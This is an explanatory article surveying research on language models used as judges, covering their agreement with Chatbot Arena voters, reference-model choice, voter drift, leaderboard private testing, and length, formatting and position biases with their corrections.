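The kappas understate how well the judges agreed with the voters. The judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of battles, and each tie counted as a disagreement because the voters had no ties. If the left and right answers won equally often, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter on about 70% of the battles in which it named a winner, Sonnet on 64% and Luna on 54%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports similar agreement with single votes on 4,676 Arena battles, at 67% for a single judge and 72.5% for averaged judge scores.

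Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles from each pair to see how many verdicts it takes to reliably identify the voters' winner. On 22 of 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough. On eight pairs, it took 50 or more human votes, so a verdict from a well-matched judge can be less noisy than a vote. But even the largest samples did not reliably identify the voters' winner on six pairs with Sonnet, eight with Opus and 16 with Luna. These failures were mainly due to bias, which is also the factor that limits the benefit of extra verdicts in Dorner and colleagues' bound.

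### What a second judge adds

People who have no human votes often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. A single judge's significant results matched the voters' 80% of the time on average, while results that two judges shared matched the voters' 90% of the time.

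All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's errors. Luna found a significant winner for 14 of the 23 pairs and was right about seven. When Han and Kim kept only the results that Haiku also reached, eight remained and seven of them were right. Using Flash-Lite instead of Haiku to check Luna gave the same numbers. But this left 15 of the 23 pairs without a result, so coverage fell to 35%.

Comparing Haiku's verdicts with Flash-Lite's did not help, because both judges got the same 22 of 23 pairs right and made the same error on the other. Without human votes, a user cannot tell whether two judges that agree are both right or both wrong. Agreement is even less reliable on single battles. In Arena's own study of twelve judges, even unanimous verdicts matched the voter only 60.6% of the time.

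A second judge can therefore help expose a bad one, but using it risks discarding many correct results. A small set of human votes would show which judge to trust.

### Why the smaller judges came closer to the voters

Haiku and Flash-Lite are cheaper and less capable than Opus and Sonnet, yet they reproduced the human ranking better. The immediate reason is that the judges favoured different companies' systems. Han and Kim compared the judges' scores with the voters', counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Opus scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 higher than the voters did, and Sonnet scored them 0.07 higher. Haiku scored them 0.10 lower and Flash-Lite 0.11 lower. Luna did not favour OpenAI's systems but scored Anthropic's 0.25 higher. All five judges scored Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than the voters did.

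Voters had put the three Anthropic systems in the last three places, so judges that rated them higher departed from the human order. Opus and Sonnet moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. Luna raised the three systems most and had the lowest tau. Haiku and Flash-Lite rated them even lower than voters did, and gave higher ratings to the Google and OpenAI systems, which held the top four places. This widened the gap between the top and bottom systems but left the human order almost intact, much as the decisive judges in JuStRank did.

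This also complicates the evidence on self-preference, where a judge favors its own company's systems. Flash-Lite, a Google model, scored Google's systems 0.16 higher than the voters did, but Haiku, from a rival company, also scored them 0.13 higher. Much of the difference may therefore reflect that Google's systems were strong.

It is not known why the larger judges rated the Anthropic systems more highly. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. Suppose a voter prefers a friendly, well-organised answer with a wrong date to a plainer, accurate one. A judge that notices the error and prefers the plainer answer gives a better verdict but agrees less with the voter than a judge that misses the error. The higher taus of Haiku and Flash-Lite show that their preferences are closer to those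 of Arena's voters, but ground truth would be needed to establish whether their verdicts are more correct.

The study also doesn't show that small judges match voters better in general, since Luna, another low-cost model, did worst. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering, so the setting may explain its result. The finding about replication also depends on Luna. With only nine systems, the taus are coarse, and a judge that disagreed with voters at the same rate but at random could have produced any of them. The evidence that the errors were systematic comes from the company preferences. Han and Kim used one prompt, in English, although more than a third of the battles were in other languages. They also didn't correct for length or formatting, whose effects a later section covers. Even with these limits, the judges differed too widely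 to assume that any capable model will do as a judge.

### The choice of reference model

A model judge's ranking also depends on which answers it compares. AlpacaFarm saved money by comparing every system with one fixed reference model, and many later tests do the same. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters. Five open-weight judges each compared the answers of every pair of 22 models on 750 requests, for a total of 866,250 verdicts. The researchers could then compare the rankings produced with each model as the only reference.

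The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of judge, which evaluators usually make with great care. Tau with Arena's human ranking was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best reference than with the worst, depending on the judge. With GPT-OSS 20B as judge, tau fell from 0.51 to 0.20, so the share of pairs ordered differently from the voters' ranking rose from a quarter to 40%. When the judges compared all pairs, the gap in tau between the best and worst judge was 0.18.

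The worst reference was typically a very strong or very weak model. When a judge compares models only with a reference, a request helps rank two models only if the judge's verdicts on them differ. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests did not help rank the rest. With o3 as the reference, the verdicts on two models differed on an average of 45% of requests, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative reference.

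These percentages determine how large a test has to be. Suppose model A does better than model B on 55% of the requests that separate them. An evaluator needs 617 of those separating requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many takes 1,372 requests in total with o3 as the reference and about 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the 750 in this widely used set.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a reference from the middle of the field and replacing it as the field improves. For three models, comparing all the pairs takes no more comparisons than comparing each model with an outside reference. But a better reference cannot correct the judge's own errors. Even with all pairs compared, the five judges reached taus of only 0.33 to 0.51 with the human ranking, far below the 0.83 in JuStRank. A likely reason is that these 22 models were of similar age, whereas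 JuStRank's 63 systems probably differed more in quality. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) found that judging against a single reference ranks systems well only within certain ranges of ability, even when the overall correlation is high. A high tau across a long list may therefore be weak evidence that the top few models are in the right order.

### One voter per battle

All of these studies treat human votes as the standard, but a single vote is unreliable. For *BrowserArena* (2025), people compared two models' attempts at a web task, and new annotators then judged the same attempts. The majority of the new annotators matched the original vote 63.2% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 57.6% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over when to call a tie. Without ties, agreement between annotators rose to 83%.

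Votes this noisy limit how well any judge can do on single battles, and they make it hard to recognise errors that judges share. In Han and Kim's study, the three low-cost judges all named a winner in 2,351 battles. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or some voters may have clicked the wrong button or had unusual tastes, in which case every competent judge would disagree with them. Nobody can separate these explanations with only one vote per battle.

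Over many battles, the voters' random errors average out. The three judges shared only one error among the 23 pairs of models with a clear human winner, which suggests that voters' errors caused much of the judges' shared disagreement with them on single battles. Rankings are therefore a fairer test of a judge than single votes, as long as the voters don't share a bias.

### Voters who grow stricter

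Human voters' standards also change over time. As the first section described, the share of votes that reject both answers has risen even for pairs of unchanged models. Chen and colleagues traced this to the voters. They tracked individual voters by network address and found that the share rose by 1.90 percentage points a month for the same voter. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they arrived. Harder requests and changes to the site did not explain the trend.

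The models in Arena's battles improved by 245 Elo points on average between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles at the start and 20.6% at the end, so their expectations had risen about as fast as the models' quality.

This drift hardly affects the order of models, as the first section explained, but it can shrink the gaps between them. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count a vote against both answers as half a win for each model, so more of these votes bring the ratings closer together, as draws do. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and stricter voters reduce those votes from 64% to 50% of all votes, its lead falls from 75 Elo points to 58.

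A human label that says whether an answer is acceptable needs a date, because a judge tuned to match labels from 2023 would be too lenient for the voters of 2024. Chen and colleagues corrected for this drift using unchanged models that stay on the site. They estimated each month's drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, which cut the average monthly rise for a given model from 1.40 points to 0.19. Their data end in August 2024, and they can't show whether voters raised their standards or learned to spot more flaws.

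### Private testing and unequal sampling

The way a site selects and samples models can also distort a human ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* audited Arena with data on 2 million battles and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after their model seemed to receive too few battles.

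Researchers found that some companies tested many versions of a model anonymously and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. A rating based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so the highest of several ratings is on average too high. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them.

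They also found that battles were unevenly distributed among models. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Extra battles make a model's rating more precise without in themselves raising it, and they give the developer more of the requests that Arena's visitors type. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of requests from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

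Arena disputed much of this in a published reply. It said that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers. It also pointed out that a model judge, not people, had scored the Arena-Hard experiment, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points, so the 17-point gap between them was ordinary noise.

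The main dispute was over how much private testing raises a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated gains of 50 points or more, but that figure depends on how different the researchers assumed the versions to be. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. Chance alone would produce a similar gain. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average.

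Arena's estimate is more credible than the simulation, but even 11 points is more than the recent gap between first and second place. New votes remove only the part of the advantage that came from luck. If the versions really differ, the developer can keep the one that voters like best, and that advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model, but that is true only as far as voters' preferences match what users need. Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after the release if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel.

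Private testing also makes it harder to check a judge against the leaderboard. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, there is no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one the developer offers to the public. A researcher who collects answers from the public version and compares a judge's ranking with Arena's may be comparing two different models, and would then wrongly attribute the mismatch to the judge.

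## Do judges rank models by correctness?

A judge that matched human votes perfectly might still fail to rank models by how often they are right, because votes show which answers people prefer. Exam questions allow a direct test because they have an answer key. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had judges compare models' answers without seeing the key, then checked the resulting ranking against the models' actual scores.

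### Ranking models without the answer key

The test used five well-known benchmarks. For the accuracy ranking, models answered in each benchmark's usual format, and a program or a grading model marked their answers against the key. For the judged ranking, Remeli and Hardt removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out an answer, and left out questions that make no sense without options. The judge saw two answers to the same question and had to choose the one it thought more likely to be correct, with no ties allowed. A Bradley–Terry fit turned these verdicts into ratings.

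The same judge also graded each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted, again without the answer key. The table shows how many pairs of models each method put in the wrong order when the judge was GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Content | Models | Misordered when comparing | Misordered when grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12 | 6% | 5% |
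| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level questions | 10 | 9% | 7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 7% | 5% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 13 | 8% | 5% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 20% | 38% |

On the first four benchmarks, the comparisons nearly reproduced the accuracy ranking, with a Kendall's tau above 0.8. The judges in Han and Kim's study had a median tau of 0.67 with human voters, but they ranked different models. On GSM8K and BBH, the judge produced its ranking by comparing only about 20% to 30% of the possible pairs of answers.

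The paper's abstract reports a Spearman correlation (another measure of how far two rankings agree) above 0.9 across all five benchmarks, but the SimpleQA result does not fit that claim. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so 20% means 11 misordered pairs and a tau of 0.6. An appendix table gives a tau of 0.56, which means 12 misordered pairs. A tau of 0.6 usually goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.8. The paper's section on metrics limits the 0.9 figure to four of the five benchmarks, which is the more reliable claim.

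### Comparing answers and grading them

GPT-OSS 20B answers only 4.9% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, yet its comparisons ordered 80% of the pairs of models correctly. It helps that choosing the more plausible of two answers takes less knowledge than producing the right one. Suppose model A is right on 50% of questions and model B on 40%, independently of each other. A alone is right on 30% of questions, B alone on 20%, and on the other half they are both right or both wrong. If the judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time when there is only one, and tosses a coin otherwise, A wins

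0.30 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 51%

of the comparisons. With enough questions this small lead puts A first, as long as the judge's errors are noise and not bias.

Grading can lose such a faint signal. Suppose the judge gives one answer an 80% chance of being right and another 60%. It will pass both if it grades them separately, but pick the first if it compares them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this loss on 7,000 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena requests. GPT-5 gave both answers the same mark out of 100 in 59.8% of pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. Where the marks were tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. However, comparing did worse than marking in a stricter test that required choosing the best of four answers.

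Remeli and Hardt's results for five judges on SimpleQA are also mixed.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Tau when comparing | Tau when grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

Comparing answers worked better than grading them for three of the four weak judges. Even so, Phi-4 and Gemma were not usable, because they still misordered about 40% of the pairs, and guessing would misorder 50%. Grading worked better for o3, which can answer many of the questions correctly.

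Phi-4's grading failed because it marked 76.7% of non-answers on SimpleQA as incorrect. Some models, especially Claude models, often decline to answer a question they are unsure about. The accuracy ranking counts only the questions a model attempted, so Phi-4's errors pushed these cautious models down the list. The comparing judges never saw non-answers, because Remeli and Hardt had removed every pair that contained one. Comparing may therefore have done better on SimpleQA partly because the task was easier.

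A very lenient grader can still rank models well, as Gemma did. It passed 91.3% of the attempted answers, although even the best model was right only about half the time. But most of the answers it rejected came from the weakest models. It rejected 8% to 22% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1% to 2% of those from the three most accurate.

Comparing and grading performed about equally well across all five benchmarks. GPT-OSS 20B had an average tau of 0.80 when comparing and 0.76 when grading, but all of that lead came from SimpleQA. Comparing also took two to five times as many calls to the judge. It is most useful as a precaution when nobody knows how well the judge understands the questions.

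### When both answers are right, or both wrong

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose between them by correctness. In the example above, the judge chose each model in half of those comparisons. If it had instead chosen B in 55% of them, A's overall win rate would have dropped to 48.5% and B would have come first.

In practice these comparisons favoured the more accurate models. When Remeli and Hardt fitted ratings to them alone, the average tau fell only from 0.80 to 0.68, which means 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Ratings fitted only to comparisons with exactly one correct answer were often better than ratings fitted to all comparisons, cutting the share of misordered pairs from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH.

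Judges must therefore be using something other than correctness to distinguish strong models from weak ones. One such cue is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model keeps writing after its final answer, either repeating a phrase or inventing further questions and answering them. They had a model look for echo in the BBH answers, and it flagged 65% of them overall, ranging from none of GPT-4o's to 97.8% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. More accurate models echoed less, and judges preferred answers without echo.

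To test whether echo itself changes verdicts, researchers took 500 pairs of BBH answers without echo and added it to one answer in each pair by repeating the question and answer three times at the end. The judge, o3, had originally preferred answer A in 65% of the pairs. Adding echo to A cut this to 29%, and adding it to B raised it to 81%, a gap of 52 percentage points. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the gap was 7 points. Its 95% confidence interval included zero but extended to 21 points, so a moderate effect is possible there too.

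The experiment shows how a ranking can be right partly for the wrong reason. Failing to stop is a real fault, and in this group of models it was correlated with wrong answers. But a developer could train a model to stop on time without making it more accurate, and it would then win more of these comparisons. Judges also can't use this cue to separate two models that never echo. Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons, but they did correct the ratings for length, formatting and family preference, which changed the rankings only slightly.

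### Closely matched models

Remeli and Hardt made the ranking task easier by leaving out models that were within one percentage point of another model's accuracy, which removed 22% of the candidates on average. When they put these models back for GSM8K, the list grew from 27 models to 41 and tau fell from 0.85 to 0.82. The small drop suggests that the filter didn't inflate the result much, but tau over such a long list is a weak test of whether judges correctly order models with similar accuracy.

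*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software, on customer-service work for a simulated shop and airline. Mostly automatic checks determined whether each agent had completed the task, and a judge scored the transcript. The judge's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by completed tasks. But when two agents' completion rates were within ten percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart.

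The 31% has a confidence interval from 12% to 50%, and some of the errors may be in the completion rates, which are estimates too. The judges also scored transcripts one at a time instead of comparing them.

### From exam questions to advice, writing and safety

All five benchmarks use questions with known answers, and the judge's instructions asked about correctness. The close match with accuracy may not carry over to tasks like giving career advice or writing short stories, where two responses can differ in many ways without either being incorrect. Such comparisons resemble the pairs in which both answers are right, where o3's verdicts changed a great deal when only the presentation changed. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether the match holds for these tasks.

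Presentation may influence judges more when they compare answers than when they score them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrote the losing answer of a pair in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style. This changed the judge's preference in about 35% of pairs when the judge compared the answers and in 9% when it scored them separately. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) also found that comparing answers amplifies a judge's preference for long answers and an authoritative tone.

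Tripathi and colleagues also gave judges pairs of answers that followed every formatting instruction equally well. Judges that scored each answer separately gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but judges that compared the two answers directly called a tie in only 2% to 7%. Forcing a choice can therefore reveal a real difference that separate scores would hide, but it can also lead judges to report a difference where there is none. The four judges were open-weight models from 2024, and two were very small, so stronger judges may be harder to distract.

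The evidence on advice is more favourable to comparison. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judges assessed specific features of advice for 300 situations. They agreed on 88% of pairs when they compared the advice and on 75% when they scored each piece separately. Comparisons matched the majority of human rankers 73% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% for separate scores. Separate scores worked better for overall quality than for these features, so the best method depends on what the judge assesses.

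People don't reliably judge correctness either. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 of the customer-service conversations. The agent had failed to complete the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A model judge that read only the conversation did little better. When a judge could also see the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the software, 20% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations in that larger set. A judge needs evidence to assess correctness, and medical or legal advice often doesn't include it.

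Comparisons also pose a problem for safety, because they don't show whether either answer is acceptable. If every model gives dangerous advice, one of them still ranks first. Rare failures also hardly affect a rating, so anyone who needs to know how often a model fails has to count the failures directly. A model that gives a disastrous answer to one request in a thousand loses at most 0.1 percentage points of its win rate, which it can make up with slightly more pleasant answers to other requests.

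### What a panel of judges adds

A common response to unreliable judges is to use several and take the majority vote. If nine judges made independent errors and each were usually right, the majority would be right far more often than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether judges' errors are independent enough for this to work.

The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them.

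The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of the actual panel. If k judges have equally noisy errors with an average correlation φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

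9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes

Five judges already provide 1.96. However many similar judges someone adds, the total can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

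Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, and a panel with one judge per company was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one method that helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

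Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because nine judges can agree on a sensible reading of an ambiguous sentence that only a minority of people chose. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third on which people disagreed most. But on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the better one is known, the panel was still worth only 1.99 independent votes.

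A panel is still useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on their own, so the majority vote was 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random. Kohli points out that earlier work in favour of panels had also compared them with the average judge rather than the best one. Han and Kim's five-judge majority likewise ranked models better than three of its members and worse than the other two.

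A panel can also balance its judges' opposing biases, but it can't remove a bias they all share. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family. A panel drawn mostly from one family would therefore tilt the ranking, while a balanced panel could offset some of these preferences.

Newer judges still share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of text. Despite this difference, in the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Mistaken human labels could explain part of the overlap.

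Bodhwani and colleagues found that averaging four judges' scores didn't help rank closely matched agents either. The averaged scores ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of 87 close pairs, the same number as the best single judge. They did better by declining to rank agents whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise, which roughly halved the error rate on the remaining close pairs, to 14.8%.

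## Experiments on length, formatting and answer order

### Changing one feature at a time

In the echo experiment in the previous section, researchers changed one feature of an answer, left the rest alone and counted the verdicts that changed. Researchers also use this design to measure the effects of other aspects of presentation, such as length, formatting and answer order.

Past verdicts alone can't isolate these effects. For example, a judge can pick the longer answer in 56% of comparisons without any length bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time whatever its length. The judge then picks the longer answer in 48 of those 60 pairs and 8 of the other 40, for a total of 56.

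Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built answer pairs that separate the two explanations. For 50 questions, a model expanded a short answer without adding facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that favors only length will choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that attends to content will choose it only in the second.

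Another set tested formatting by pairing a plain-prose answer with the same content in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. One more set tested answer order by pairing two identical answers.

The right verdict on all these pairs is a tie, except for those with cut answers. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the other. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs, picks the shorter in 20% and declares a tie in the rest has a length bias of +0.40. Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025, and all of them have since been superseded.

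| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Preferred the complete answer to the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

All five judges distinguished complete answers from cut ones, so none of them ignored content. Three also favoured padded answers. Claude favoured the shorter answer, but only by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance.

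### Answer order

The usual check for position bias is the swap test, in which the judge reads each pair in both orders, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. On identical answers, no judge's position bias exceeded 0.04, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. But identical answers are an easy test, because a judge can detect that they match and call a tie. On 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, judges named a winner in the original order but did not pick the same answer after the swap in about 8% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge. Most of these original verdicts favoured the first answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 favoured the first answer and eight the second, a net lean towards the first of 6.5% of all pairs. The other judges' net lean was between about 2% and 6%.

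Position bias was therefore small for these judges, though larger than the identical pairs suggest. It can be much larger for other judges. Soumik cites Bellibatlu's 2026 benchmark, JudgeSense, on which eight of nine judges always chose answer A in pairwise tasks. People show position bias too, and the left-hand answer had an advantage in some of Arena's votes.

Evaluators have several ways to handle pairs where the judge's choice depends on the order of the answers. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge picks model A in both orders for 50, picks model B in both for 30, and switches for 20. Counting those 20 as ties, worth half a win each, gives A a win rate of 60%. Dropping them gives 62.5%. Evaluators can also show the judge each pair only once, in random order, as the AlpacaEval benchmark does. A then wins each of the 20 pairs half the time, so its win rate is still 60% on average. This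 halves the number of calls to the judge but adds noise.

The tie rule affects measured agreement more than win rates. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, and the swap test raised every judge's agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. The swap test lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, because a tie is never the right verdict there.

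### Formatting

Formatting had a much larger effect than order. A score of +0.76 means that, if there were no ties, the judge chose Markdown in 88% of pairs. Four of the five judges strongly favored Markdown, and Llama was the only judge whose length bias was as large as its formatting bias.

The judges' preference for Markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. Two readers are too few to establish what people in general prefer, especially as these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap between them and the judges near 97% is still wide.

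Some of the preference for Markdown may be reasonable, since a reader might well want headings and lists for the steps of a calculation but not for a story. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time. On creative writing, they scored +0.25 and zero respectively, while GPT-4o scored −0.45, which means it preferred prose. But each topic had only ten questions.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve biases, including responses to length, flattery and an assertive tone, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several.

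### AlpacaEval and the length correction

Length bias first became a practical problem on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm. It used the same 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference model and the judge. Its developers had not corrected for length because people in their data also liked longer answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, changed a model's score just by asking it for more or less detail. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Some of that fall may be fair, since a shorter answer can leave out something useful. Automatic judges have also given high scores to answers without useful content.

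Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated how the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. They fitted its preferences with the formula

log-odds of preferring the model's answer = (m − r) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (u − v)g

The strengths of the model and the reference are m and r, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The second term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, g, which can affect the two models differently.

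The method estimates φ, the size of the length effect, from variation between instructions. φ is high if a model wins more often on instructions where its answer is much longer than the reference's. To correct the score, the method sets d to zero for every instruction and averages the resulting win probabilities.

For example, if we leave out the difficulty term, m − r is −0.4 and φ is 1, a model whose answers are longer by one standard deviation has a length term of tanh(1), or 0.76. The log-odds are then 0.36, a win rate of 59%. At two standard deviations, the length term is 0.96 and the win rate is 64%. With equal lengths, only the −0.4 remains and the win rate is 40%, so the model had been beating the reference only because its answers were longer.

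After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when the researchers asked it for shorter or longer answers. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long as the reference answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Several open-weight models with long answers fell eight or more places.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Two simpler corrections were also tested. Averaging the separate win rates for longer and shorter answers gave a correlation of 0.95, and dividing the win rate by a function of length gave 0.96.

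A closer match with Arena suggests that the judge favored longer answers more than Arena's voters did. The corrected ranking may still be biased toward length, because those voters also tend to choose longer answers.

### Style control on Arena

Arena applies a similar correction to the human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it as style control, which adds extra terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

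log-odds that the left answer wins = a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The strengths of the two models are a and b. The four z terms compare the answers' length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each is the difference between the answers divided by their sum, and then rescaled:

z = (left − right) / (left + right)

Dividing by the sum makes the comparison proportional. Twenty extra tokens (pieces of words) give a difference of 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. The fit estimates the weight of each feature, γ, together with the models' strengths. The strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

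Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long. Correcting for formatting alone would therefore have attributed part of the effect of length to lists.

The correction left the first two places unchanged but moved many others. GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. On hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first.

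Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone. For *Sentiment Control*, a model sorted answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones. When the fit included these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

One set of style weights doesn't suit every task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on web search differently and made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default there. Scale AI also ranks models by human votes. Its ranking corrects for loading time as well as length and Markdown, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

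### When a correction removes real quality

Length is harder to separate from the quality of an answer than loading time is. A model's answers to some requests may be longer because they contain more useful content, and correcting for length can then give the model a lower score than it deserves.

Suppose a model's answers are much longer than the reference's on half of all requests and equally long on the other half. The model wins 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 60% overall. The regression attributes the difference to length and corrects the win rate to 50%, which removes a lead of 70 Elo points. This correction is right if the long answers won through padding, but it removes a real advantage if they won because they included steps that the reference had left out. The lengths and verdicts are the same in both cases, so it is impossible to determine from them alone which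 one applies.

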